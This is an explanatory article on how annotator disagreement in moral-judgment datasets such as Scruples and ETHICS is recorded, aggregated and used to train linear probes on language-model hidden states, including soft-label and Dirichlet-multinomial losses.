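# Annotator disagreement and label distributions in probing language models on contested moral questions

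## Moral verdicts, probes and the difference between popular and reflective judgment

Researchers who study moral judgment often collect short cases and ask several people to judge each one. A verdict is one person's moral judgment of one case, such as "the author is in the wrong". People frequently disagree about the same case, and some datasets record only the most common verdict while others record how many people gave each one. This difference matters for the study of language models because researchers use such data to train probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's internal state. A probe can learn only the distinctions present in its training data, and a split vote can have very different causes.

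In an invented case judged by 100 people, a woman sells an old car to her neighbour and the brakes fail within a week. Sixty of the readers say she did wrong. The story is long, and many of the sixty skipped a line in the middle where she warns him about the brakes and cuts the price. Others of the sixty read that line, could not decide whether a warning was enough, and would answer differently on another day.

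In the other case, a man refuses to pay for his father's nursing home because his father walked out when he was four and never sent money. Again sixty readers say "wrong", because they believe children owe their parents care whatever the parents did. The other forty believe a parent can forfeit that care. Everybody understood the story, and they all give the same answer a month later or after an evening of hearing the other side.

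The majority label, which keeps only the most frequent verdict, is "wrong" for both the car and the nursing home. The label distribution, or soft label, is the share of annotators (the people who supply the verdicts) who gave each verdict. For both cases it is 60% "wrong" and 40% "not wrong". With only two possible answers, a single number, the vote share, gives the whole distribution. Both cases are contested because their vote share is far from 0 and from 1. The label distribution distinguishes them from a case on which 98 people in 100 agree, but not from each other.

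The two cases split for different reasons. Much of the car case's 60% comes from misreading and from within-person instability, the tendency of one person to give different verdicts on the same case on different occasions. The nursing home case shows between-person disagreement, meaning that different people would consistently give different verdicts. A single round of votes can't separate these sources because each person answers only once. A second round would identify people whose verdicts change, but a reader who skips the same line both times will give the same answer, and that mistake will show only if someone points out the line.

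### What a probe measures

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and hidden states with 2,048 entries. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of the input from hidden states. The language model stays fixed while the probe is trained. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the two are trained separately and for different tasks.

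To train a probe on majority labels, a researcher gathers cases and gives each a number y, 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong". The language model processes every case, and the researcher saves the hidden state h from one chosen layer, either at the last token, as in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), or averaged over all tokens. Some cases go aside for testing. On the others the probe computes

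p = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is one more number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b, step by step, to shrink the loss −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when p lies near the correct label and grows steeply when p is confidently wrong. The researcher then counts how often p falls on the right side of one half for the cases set aside. That fraction is the probe's accuracy. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe draws a flat boundary at right angles to it.

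High accuracy on unseen cases shows that such a boundary exists at that layer and that the information is easy to extract, but it doesn't by itself show that the probe detects moral meaning. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 240 sentence pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Accuracy, averaged over the layers of OLMo-2 1B, was about 95% after only 4,000 steps of the model's training. But the sentences in each pair differ in one morally loaded word, and a probe can do well by detecting that word. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 harder pairs that keep the verb and change something milder, such as whether a girl lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him. A classifier that only counts words still reaches 63% on these. A probe's success is weak evidence about moral meaning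 unless it beats that score and also works on a type of sentence absent from its training.

Belinkov's review gives other reasons to interpret probe accuracy with care. An accuracy of 87.8% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If four in five cases are labelled "wrong", a probe that always answers "wrong" scores 80%. Probes can also memorise their training data. A companion study, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), fitted probes with 2,049 parameters to 64 sentences each. With so few sentences, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of them, including a random one. Only the test sentences count as evidence, and each probe had 16, so a single error changes the accuracy by about six percentage points. One remedy that Belinkov describes is to train a second probe on shuffled labels and subtract its score, but this suits properties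 of single words better than properties of whole sentences, so it is less useful for moral cases.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of phrases in which one version was better than the other, either morally or by some other standard such as etiquette or prudence. The hidden states carried information about which standard was at stake, and the models named it correctly for 81 to 92% of the prompts. Liga and colleagues then removed or swapped the direction that carried this information in eight of the models. In seven of those, the preference for the morally better version fell by only 2 to 11%. The components that did drive the moral answers contributed about as much to answers about rudeness and imprudence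 as to answers about theft. Many of the features that had looked moral responded mainly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt.

The last limit comes from the labels, and it is the most important one for contested cases. In Reblitz-Richardson's 240 simpler pairs, the labels separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so probes trained on them detect a topic rather than a verdict. The 200 harder pairs contrast a moral version with an immoral one, so probes trained on them do learn a verdict, but it is the verdict of whoever wrote the pairs. A probe trained on majority labels predicts what most annotators said. The car and the nursing home cases both have y = 1 under majority labels and y = 0.6 under soft labels, so neither scheme trains the probe to distinguish them, even if the hidden states differ in a way that would allow it.

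### Popular, right and reflective

"Sixty per cent of these readers say the son did wrong" is a descriptive claim that can be checked by recounting their verdicts. A recount doesn't directly test the normative claim that the son did wrong. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) presented their work on *Scruples*, a dataset of forum verdicts on real-life anecdotes, as descriptive. The distinction became harder to maintain a year later with Delphi, a system that takes a short description of an act and returns a judgment such as "it's wrong".

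Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report that Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgments, mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States, and matched the annotators' labels on 92.8% of unseen examples. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, had argued of an early version that such a system can at best reproduce a poll of the people who supplied its data. They contrasted moral judgment with a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which the average of many guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. That weight did not depend on the guesses and could be checked on scales. Talat and colleagues hold that moral questions have no empirical answer of this kind for an average to approach, and they give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which is a majority view in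 parts of Europe.

They added that a system which issues verdicts is already prescribing, whatever its makers intend. The Delphi team answered in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) that the World Values Survey also reports moral opinions without endorsing them, and that treating the dominant opinion as binding would need a further argument, which they did not offer. The comparison holds for a table that identifies its respondents and gives percentages, but it is weaker for a program that replies "it's wrong" without either. Similarly, a probe's output is a descriptive estimate as long as it is reported with the population that supplied the labels, but it is no longer only descriptive once a developer uses it to score actions as right or wrong.

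A reflective judgment is the verdict a person would keep after adequate information, time, and consideration of opposing arguments. It is distinct from both what people say and what is right. Reflective stability is the degree to which a verdict, or a population's vote share, stays the same through that process. John Rawls developed a well-known earlier version of the idea, and Jiang and colleagues retrace how his view changed. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later held that general principles must also be able to correct those judgments, and he called this method of adjusting in both directions reflective equilibrium.

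A claim about reflective judgment is a claim about what people would say under better conditions. An experimenter can approximate some of those conditions by giving people the line they missed, more time, or the other side's case. In the car story, the share of "wrong" answers might drop from 60% to 15% once everybody has read the line about the brakes. In the nursing-home story, it would stay at 60%. A probe that reproduced the original 60% exactly would be equally accurate about people's initial answers to both stories, but it would be a good guide to their considered opinion only in the nursing-home story.

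A stable judgment can still be wrong, though. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill on beliefs so universal in their age that nobody could escape them without extraordinary effort, and people who all share a prejudice may still hold it after an hour of reflection. The vote share can also stay at 60% while equal numbers of people switch sides in each direction, so researchers need to measure the stability of the population and of its individual members separately.

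### How disagreement came to be kept

For a long time, the standard way to handle a split vote was to look for the one correct answer behind it. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that still underlies much of this work. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes the method as assuming one hidden true label z for each item and a set of error tendencies a for each annotator j. The probability of an observed answer y is then p(y | z, a), and the method estimates the true labels and the annotators' errors together. This is sensible when the question has a factual answer. But when the method is applied to the nursing home, and to other cases on which the same people divide in the same way, it has to count one camp's convictions as mistakes, because it treats any departure from the single true label as annotator error.

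Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against the assumption that each example has a single correct answer. They worked on medical text, where annotators mark which relation a sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence reports that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. Annotators reasonably disagreed about whether it expresses that antibiotics treat typhus, since it implies this only on a deep reading. Another sentence stated the relation outright and produced no disagreement. Aroyo and Welty called disagreement "not noise but signal" because it can reveal an ambiguous sentence, a badly drawn category or a careless worker. They also found that stricter guidelines raised agreement without raising quality, since they pushed annotators into choices they might not believe. The pattern of answers stabilized at about 15 workers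 per sentence, more than many datasets collect.

They went further and claimed that outside mathematics truth is relative and closely tied to consensus. Researchers can keep the annotators' votes without accepting that claim. Accepting it would be a problem for moral questions, because it would make the 60% the answer and erase the distinction between a popular judgment and a right one.

Later work strengthened the narrower point. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed in 2019 that disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings, which random slips would not explain. Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) gave the phenomenon its current name, which refers to plausible variation in annotation as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank sorted existing methods into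 those that resolve variation, by majority vote or by discarding disputed items, and those that learn from the separate answers. She avoided the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. In the typhus example they perhaps can, but the two camps over the nursing home think that they contradict each other, so "disagreement" is the better word there.

Perspectivism is the view that differing annotations can each be legitimate and should be kept in the data, the model and the evaluation. Xu and Jurgens credit Cabitza and colleagues with formalising it in 2023. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which may weight annotators differently but still produces one label, from strong perspectivism, which keeps the full distribution of labels and studies it.

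The most ambitious version of this argument is *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, in which Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that label variation embodies human pluralism and deserves preservation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They focus on preference data, the human comparisons of answers that developers use to train chatbots. They cite a study of two such datasets in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained less than a quarter of those cases. Where a system must still reach one decision, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a binding ruling and publish the dissents beside it. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues and describe a "consensus trap" in which annotation still treats disagreement as technical noise.

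### Three reasons that come apart

Some researchers keep individual annotators' labels because doing so helps prediction. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a model with a shared core and a separate output for each annotator to detect hate speech and six emotions. On all seven tasks, it predicted the majority label as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels alone. The spread of its outputs also tracked annotators' disagreement more closely than standard measures of uncertainty did. The gain in prediction is modest, though, and this reason for keeping individual labels would not apply to any task where aggregated labels worked best.

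Fairness to minorities is a reason to record minority verdicts even if the model becomes no more accurate. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point to annotators from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets, who drew on their own experience and read the posts differently from graduate students. Such annotators are rare on crowdwork platforms, and a majority vote almost always removes their reading. The argument of Xu and colleagues also concerns fairness. But fairness does not help in deciding which recorded verdicts rest on a misreading.

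The remaining reason is that disagreement can be evidence about the question itself, as Aroyo and Welty treated it with the typhus sentence. For a moral case, the pattern of verdicts might indicate whether the story is unclear, whether people are undecided, or whether they hold opposed values that they would keep after reflection. This use of disagreement is the one that matters for telling popular opinion from reflective judgment, and it places the greatest demands on the data. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradict themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so any set of votes is likely to include some instability. Measuring it requires repeated answers from the same people, in a dataset that identifies who gave each answer. Xu and Jurgens note that few of the datasets with separate annotations report anything about who the annotators were.

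## How Scruples turns forum votes into label distributions

Scruples records how many people gave each verdict on a story, but not who they were. Its votes come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Lourie and colleagues wanted true stories. They reasoned that fiction misrepresents the situations people face, and that crowdworkers who are paid to write stories often leave clues in the text that a model can use without understanding the case.

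### From a post to a row of counts

In one post, a stranger has sent the author a crude sexual proposition. The author pretends to accept and gives the address of a Holocaust museum. The forum asks commenters to vote by including one of five codes. The table shows the votes on this story, each code's share of all votes on a sample of 2,500 stories, and how well the extraction program recognised each code.

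| Forum code | Class in Scruples | Museum story | Share of votes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTA ("you're the asshole") | author is wrong | 17 | 29.8% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| NTA ("not the asshole") | other is wrong | 38 | 54.4% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| ESH ("everyone sucks here") | everyone is wrong | 5 | 4.8% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| NAH ("no assholes here") | nobody is wrong | 0 | 8.9% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
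| INFO ("not enough info") | more information needed | 2 | 2.1% | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Lourie and colleagues took the forum's posts and comments from November 2018 to April 2019 from a public Reddit archive. They used a set of rules to filter out deleted posts, moderators' messages and very short texts. The tag at the start of each title shows whether the event happened ("AITA") or the poster is only considering it ("WIBTA", for "would I be"). Posters sometimes edit their stories in response to comments, and an edited story could reveal the verdict to a model. The researchers therefore used the original wording, which a forum bot saves in a comment, and dropped posts for which they couldn't find it.

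Only top-level comments, which reply directly to the post, can count as votes. Lourie and colleagues excluded replies to other comments to keep the votes relevant and more independent of each other. A program searches each top-level comment for the codes, their common variants, and phrases such as "everybody sucks here". If a comment contains two codes, the first one counts unless a word like "but" or "however" between them signals a change of mind. Comments without a code are not counted, which excludes a lot of discussion. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025) collected 6,366 of the forum's threads for *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* and found that about half of the comments carried no judgment.

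The museum story has 62 votes. Dividing each count by 62 gives the label distribution: 27.4% for "author", 61.3% for "other", 8.1% for "everyone", 0% for "nobody" and 3.2% for "more information". The majority label is "other".

Reducing the five classes to a single vote share requires another decision about how to group them. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, merge YTA with ESH as "at fault" and NTA with NAH as "not at fault", and leave INFO out. By that rule, 22 of 60 voters, or 37%, blame the museum story's author. Counting only YTA as blame would give 28%. The class names also add meaning to the votes. Taken literally, NTA clears the author without judging the stranger, but Scruples names the class "other is wrong" because a separate code, NAH, covers stories in which nobody is wrong. Some commenters may not observe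 the distinction between NTA and NAH.

The full set has 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgments. The mean is 19 judgments per anecdote, but the median is eight because a few anecdotes attract thousands of votes. To check the program, Lourie and colleagues read 625 posts and 625 comments themselves. Precision in the table is the fraction of the program's labels that were right, and recall is the fraction of the real labels that it found. The F1 score, which combines the two, averages 0.92 over the five classes, but the errors are uneven. The program missed 14% of the "nobody" votes and 22% of the requests for information, and 9% of the comments it counted as YTA were something else. For an anecdote with eight votes, one misread comment moves the distribution by 12.5 percentage points.

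### Pairs of actions

Real anecdotes are long and full of excuses and complications, so Lourie and colleagues also built a simpler companion set, the Dilemmas. It contains 10,000 pairs of short action phrases taken from the titles of the posts and matched at random. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, chose the less ethical action in each pair. Pairs in the development and test sets have ten annotators, and the rest have five. In one pair, the first action is telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library, and the second is putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five annotators chose the first as less ethical.

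Workers first had to pass a check with MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which scores each worker's reliability by how well their answers agree with everyone else's. Like Dawid and Skene's method, MACE can't distinguish an unusual moral view from carelessness, so the check may have removed some sincere dissenters along with those who clicked at random. The Dilemmas may therefore show less disagreement than existed in the full pool of workers.

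Lourie and colleagues also gave 20 of the pairs to 1,000 additional annotators to test whether a few underlying traits, such as a stronger concern for fairness, could explain differences in their answers. A linear model with a handful of traits explained little of the variation, but this is weak evidence against shared moral traits. The researchers suspect the random pairing is responsible, since it often matches two unrelated actions, neither clearly worse. The measure of fit is also strict. It compares the model with a perfect description of every observed pattern of answers, and 20 two-way questions allow about a million patterns, far more than 1,000 people could produce.

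### What eight votes settle

Suppose a story has eight votes, the median number, and five of them say the author is wrong. The observed share is 0.625, but eight other readers might have voted differently. If every share from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely before the count (a uniform prior), then after k "wrong" votes out of n, the true share among readers has a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. For five out of eight this is Beta(6, 4), and its middle 95% runs from about 0.30 to 0.86. The probability that the true share is below one half is one in four, and in that case the majority label from these eight votes is the minority view among readers.

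Even a unanimous row can come from a contested story. In another Scruples anecdote, the author shut the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and all seven voters took the author's side. The same calculation puts the share of the community that would do so between 0.63 and almost 1.

More votes narrow the interval slowly. With 30 "wrong" votes out of 50, the interval still runs from 0.46 to 0.72, and narrowing it to five percentage points either way takes about 370 votes. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, similarly conclude from survey practice that a representative distribution of beliefs about a single item requires dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. Few posts attract that many. Of the 102,998 forum posts Chen and colleagues began with, only 9,998 had at least 50 usable verdicts.

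One response is to keep only threads with many comments. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) excludes posts with fewer than 50 comments, leaving 7,500 posts and about 1.26 million verdicts, an average of 168 per post. That nearly solves the sampling problem, but it changes the mix of stories. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues found in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) that posts whose official verdict was YTA drew 108 comments on average and NTA posts 79, so a cut-off at 50 favours stories in which the author comes off badly. Scruples keeps posts with few votes, so its label distributions are noisier. A probe trained on thousands of posts can average out some of this noise, but eight votes are rarely enough to establish that a particular story is contested.

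### The best score a model could reach

The noise also makes it hard to say how good a prediction is. Lourie and colleagues score a predicted distribution by its cross-entropy. For a story with N votes, of which Yⱼ went to verdict j, this is

−Σⱼ (Yⱼ / N) log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the predicted share for that verdict. Lower is better. If a story splits people exactly in half, even a perfect forecast scores log 2, or 0.69, so a perfect model would not get to zero on a dataset with contested cases. Human performance is no help as a target, because a person asked about a story gives one verdict and not a set of percentages. On a version of F1 that counts only the top answer, people scored 0.490, well below the estimated ceiling of 0.707.

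That ceiling comes from a method Lourie and colleagues named BEST, for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus. It imagines an oracle that knows, for every story, the exact probability pⱼ that a random member of the community would give verdict j. The oracle doesn't know which members will turn up to vote. The counts are then N random draws from these probabilities:

Y ~ Multinomial(p, N).

The oracle's forecast is p itself, and its score against the votes actually cast is the best that any model could expect.

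Because p is unknown, the method averages over its plausible values. It models how p varies between stories with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of shares that add up to one, with a parameter αⱼ for each verdict. The uniform prior in the eight-vote example is the simplest case, with two verdicts and both parameters equal to one. Fitting the parameters to the vote counts of all the stories gives an estimate α̂. The plausible values of p for a single story then follow Dirichlet(α̂ + Y), which combines the general pattern with that story's own votes, Y. A computer draws one p from this distribution for each story, scores the draws against the votes as if they were the oracle's forecasts, repeats this 2,000 to 10,000 times and averages the scores.

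The BEST estimate for the Anecdotes test set is 0.742. The best model of 2020, a version of the early language model RoBERTa with an output layer designed for vote counts, scored 1.030. A forecast that ignores the story and always gives the overall frequencies in the table would score about 1.13 if every vote counted equally. This suggests that the model achieved roughly a quarter of the improvement that depends on reading the story. The comparison is rough because Lourie and colleagues weight every story equally, and they report 1.609 for their own baselines that ignore the text. Giving each of the five verdicts an equal share also scores 1.609. The model achieved two thirds of the possible improvement on that score, but equal shares are a very poor guess. On the Dilemmas, the best model scored 0.566, against a BEST estimate of 0.498 and 0.693 for a coin toss.

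BEST rests on three assumptions: votes are independent, the true distributions roughly follow a Dirichlet, and the number of votes on a story is unrelated to the verdicts. In simulations, the estimate came within 0.1% of the true score on data resembling the Anecdotes, and within 1.1% when each item had only three annotators. It also remained accurate when the true distributions were a mixture of Dirichlets. But the simulations drew every vote independently, so they don't test what happens when voters influence each other. If voters do, their votes cluster more than the story alone would explain, BEST treats the clustering as real agreement, and the target of 0.742 is too demanding. The third assumption fails, because Nguyen and colleagues found that authors who are judged to be in the wrong attract more comments. It is unclear how much this affects the estimate.

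### Whose votes they are

The interval from 0.30 to 0.86 accounts only for chance in which forum members answered. More votes would narrow it even if the forum's members judged quite differently from everybody else. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) provide some evidence on who these members are in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole*. They identified 105,376 users who had stated their age and gender in their own posts. Of these, 69% were women, and the median birth year was 1998. People who disclose such details may differ from those who don't, although Hou and colleagues found no strong differences in activity between the two groups.

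These characteristics affect the verdicts a little. In 126,716 comments, commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear an author of their own gender. The difference rose to 5.4 points when the other party was of the opposite gender. An effect of that size would hardly change a 60% vote share. Opinions about what children owe their parents could differ much more between this young, English-speaking forum and another population, but a study of age and gender within the forum can't measure that difference.

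The forum's mix of verdicts also changes over time. NTA made up 65% of official verdicts in 2018 and 55% in 2019, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In the winter of 2022–23 it made up 72%, according to *amitheasshole flairs*, a page of statistics from the forum's bot. People may have posted different stories, or readers may have become more lenient.

Every story also comes from one of the people involved. In the nursing-home case, the son would write the post and decide how much to say about his father's reasons for leaving. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that authors who describe themselves in the passive voice are more often judged not at fault, though this is only a correlation. Vote shares in Scruples therefore reflect judgments of one person's account, and a reader who heard the father's side might vote differently without changing any moral belief.

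### Votes that other people can see

On the forum's page, the comments appear below the reply form, so readers can vote without looking at them but can also scroll down and read them first. In 2022–23, the comment that ended up on top appeared 14.5 minutes after the post on average, so someone who arrived an hour later could already see it. The forum also gives points towards a public rank to whoever wrote the most upvoted judgment, which gives commenters a reason to guess what the crowd will like instead of saying what they think.

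After 18 hours a bot displays an official verdict. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as the code in the top-scoring comment, while Goglia and colleagues describe it as the code whose comments have the most upvotes in total. Scruples instead counts each comment once, regardless of its upvotes. Chen and colleagues made the same choice because upvotes concentrate on the leading verdict. Counting comments removes that distortion, but earlier comments may still have influenced later ones.

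Chen and colleagues tested such influence directly. They recruited 2,159 people online to judge dilemmas from the forum, then showed some of them what percentage of forum users had agreed with their verdict, but no arguments. They counted a judgment as weakened if the person changed sides or became less confident. This happened to 5.3% of judgments when people saw no percentage and 15.9% when they did. Among people who learned that they were in the minority, the figure was 27.3%.

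It is less certain that real threads converge in this way. Goglia and colleagues compared votes before and after the bot announced the official verdict. Later commenters kept to the same side of the blame question as the verdict but moved away from its exact code, which the researchers interpret as resistance to the majority. However, only 1% of users voted again after the announcement, so the two groups are almost entirely different people, and those who arrive late may be a different sort of reader. Neither result measures how far Scruples' vote shares differ from what isolated readers would have said, but both are reasons to doubt that eight comments are eight independent opinions.

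### Requests for more information

Scruples counts INFO, a request for more information, as a fifth verdict, even though a commenter who writes it hasn't judged anybody. This can noticeably change the label distribution when a post has few votes. In one post, which Lourie and colleagues present as a clean-cut example, the author had planned an entire gym routine around a single machine. Five votes were for "author", one for "other", one for "nobody" and two for "more information". So 56% of the votes blame the author, compared with 71% if INFO is excluded. Chen and colleagues and Hou and colleagues discard INFO votes, and the 7,500-post dataset also excludes them.

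That is the sensible choice for a probe of moral verdicts, provided that the researcher keeps the count in a separate column. If several readers of the car story had asked whether the seller mentioned the brakes, their questions would suggest that part of the split came from missing or overlooked facts. But only 2.1% of votes are in this class, so most rows of eight contain no such request, and a researcher can infer very little from its absence.

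### Keeping only the cases people agree on

A benchmark that appeared in the same month as Scruples does the opposite and removes contested cases. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, wanted to measure how well models know widely shared moral judgments, so the more than 130,000 examples in their ETHICS dataset deliberately exclude ambiguous dilemmas. New workers relabelled each example, and the thresholds varied by task:

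- For justice, duties and short everyday scenarios, at least four of five workers had to agree.
- For character traits, all three workers had to agree.
- For rankings of how pleasant situations are, a majority of seven workers had to agree with every comparison in the set.
- For longer stories, which come from r/AmItheAsshole, a post needed at least 100 votes with at least 95% on one side.

The four-of-five rule alone would often let contested cases through. If 60% of people would call an act wrong, five random workers will reach a four-to-one or unanimous result 42% of the time, and if people are evenly split, they will do so 37.5% of the time. ETHICS avoids such cases mostly because its writers were instructed to produce clear ones. The rule for forum posts sets a much higher threshold, but it adds up upvotes. Because upvotes gather on the leading verdict, a post could pass at 95% even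 if a noticeable minority of the comments dissented.

The car and the nursing home would both fail the 95% rule, so a probe trained on ETHICS would learn from near-consensus cases and have to extrapolate to contested ones. Hendrycks and colleagues separately collected about 1,000 contested posts, with agreement between 40% and 60%, to test whether a model's uncertainty could identify them. The best of their three models scored 69%, where chance is 50%.

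### Asking for a view or for the application of a rule

How much annotators disagree also depends on their task. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a belief set out in the guidelines. They split 60 annotators into three equal groups and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

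Agreement on Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third. So formal wording alone did not raise agreement, and people without detailed rules fell back on their own opinions. Forum voters resemble the third group because they have a set of codes but little guidance on applying them, so their votes are descriptive in practice.

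Strict guidelines can produce high agreement by themselves, as Aroyo and Welty saw. A rule that adult children must always pay for a parent's care would make annotators nearly unanimous on the nursing-home case. For parts of ETHICS, workers had to predict other people's judgments. Those who ranked situations by pleasantness had to take the perspective of a typical person from the United States, and those who judged excuses had to consider what an everyday reasonable person might say. A worker could think the son is right to refuse and still expect most people to condemn him.

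## Fitting a probe to a distribution of verdicts

A probe trained on majority labels outputs a number between 0 and 1. Every training label is 0 or 1, so for a group of stories with similar hidden states, the output that minimises the loss is the fraction of those stories whose majority said "wrong". An output of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of people would say "wrong". Suppose 60% of readers would condemn each story in the group. If about a hundred people vote on each one, the majority label is "wrong" about 98% of the time, and the best output is 0.98. If only nine people vote, chance reverses the majority more often, and the best output is 0.73.

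A score of 0.5 is just as ambiguous. It may come from stories that each split readers evenly. It may also arise because the hidden states lack the detail to separate stories that everybody condemns from stories that nobody condemns, so an equal mix of the two gets a score of 0.5 even though none of the stories is contested. As Lourie and colleagues explain, 0.5 can mean either an even chance that everyone picks a verdict or certainty that half of people pick it.

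### Vote shares and vote counts as targets

The simplest remedy is to replace the label y in the loss with the vote share s:

−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)].

This loss is lowest at p = s. For the nursing-home case, where s = 0.6, it is 0.67 at p = 0.6 and 1.85 at p = 0.99. Under the majority label, the loss at p = 0.99 would have been only 0.01. With more than two verdicts, the probe computes one score per verdict, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares pⱼ that add up to one. The loss becomes −Σⱼ sⱼ log pⱼ, the cross-entropy on soft labels.

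Soft labels stop the output from depending on how many people voted, but a probe that can't separate the two kinds of story in the mixed region still does best by outputting 0.5 for all of them. Soft labels also discard the number of votes, so five "wrong" votes out of eight give the same target as 500 out of 800, and both stories have equal influence on the probe.

Cross-entropy on counts, −Σⱼ Yⱼ log pⱼ, uses the number of votes Yⱼ for each verdict instead of the share. This treats every vote as a separate training example, so a story with 2,000 votes has 250 times the influence of a story with eight. A linear probe can't fit every story, so a few stories with many votes can dominate the direction it learns. The weighting would be reasonable if the probe could fit every story and the votes were independent.

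### A distribution over vote shares

Lourie and colleagues deal with the mixed region by changing the output. Instead of a single set of shares, the model predicts a Dirichlet distribution over possible shares. In a linear probe, each verdict gets its own weights and a positive parameter

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ).

As in the BEST estimate, a story's true shares come from Dirichlet(α) and its N votes are random draws from them, but the probe computes new parameters for every story instead of using one set for the whole dataset. Averaging over all possible shares gives the probability of the observed counts, which is the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution:

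P(Y | α) = [Γ(N + 1) Γ(A) / Γ(N + A)] × Πⱼ [Γ(Yⱼ + αⱼ) / (Γ(Yⱼ + 1) Γ(αⱼ))].

Here A is the sum of the αⱼ, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions (Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers). The loss is −log P(Y | α). Lourie and colleagues print Γ(Yⱼ) where the standard formula has Γ(Yⱼ + 1). Because Γ(0) is infinite, their version fails whenever a verdict receives no votes, as the verdict "nobody" did in the museum story. This gamma term doesn't involve α, so a program can leave it out of training.

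The predicted share for verdict j is αⱼ / A, which is what a softmax would give. The new information is A, the concentration. The table compares three outputs for a two-way question, all of which predict that 60% of people will say "wrong".

| Parameters ("wrong", "not wrong") | Middle 95% of the vote share | Chance that eight votes all agree | Chance of five "wrong" and three "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
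| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.01 to 1.00 | 42% | 8% |
| (6, 4) | 0.30 to 0.86 | 6% | 21% |
| (60, 40) | 0.50 to 0.69 | 2% | 27% |

With parameters (60, 40), the probe predicts that the story is contested. With (0.6, 0.4), most of the probability is near the two ends, with a 43% chance that the vote share is below 10% or above 90%. The story may therefore well be clear-cut, but the probe can't determine in which direction. The middle row is the distribution produced by updating a uniform prior on eight real votes, split five to three, so it represents about as much certainty about the vote share as seeing those votes would give.

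The last two columns show how the votes determine the concentration, A. The loss favours a small A when stories with similar hidden states receive unanimous votes, some one way and some the other, and a large A when the votes on each story keep splitting five to three. Stories with a single vote provide no information about A, because all three outputs give that vote a 60% chance of being "wrong".

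The concentration A can be misleading for two reasons. When forum commenters copy each other, their votes agree more than their private opinions do, which makes the fitted A too small. The loss also doesn't force A to be small for a story unlike any in the training set. Since each αⱼ is the exponential of a linear function, A can become very large far from the training data, where high confidence is least justified.

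### One output per annotator

If a dataset identifies its annotators, a researcher can model them separately. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues give each annotator k an output pₖ = σ(wₖ · h + bₖ) and sum the ordinary loss over the annotators who labelled the case. The fraction of outputs above one half is the predicted vote share s, and the variance of these binary predictions, s(1 − s), measures the expected disagreement.

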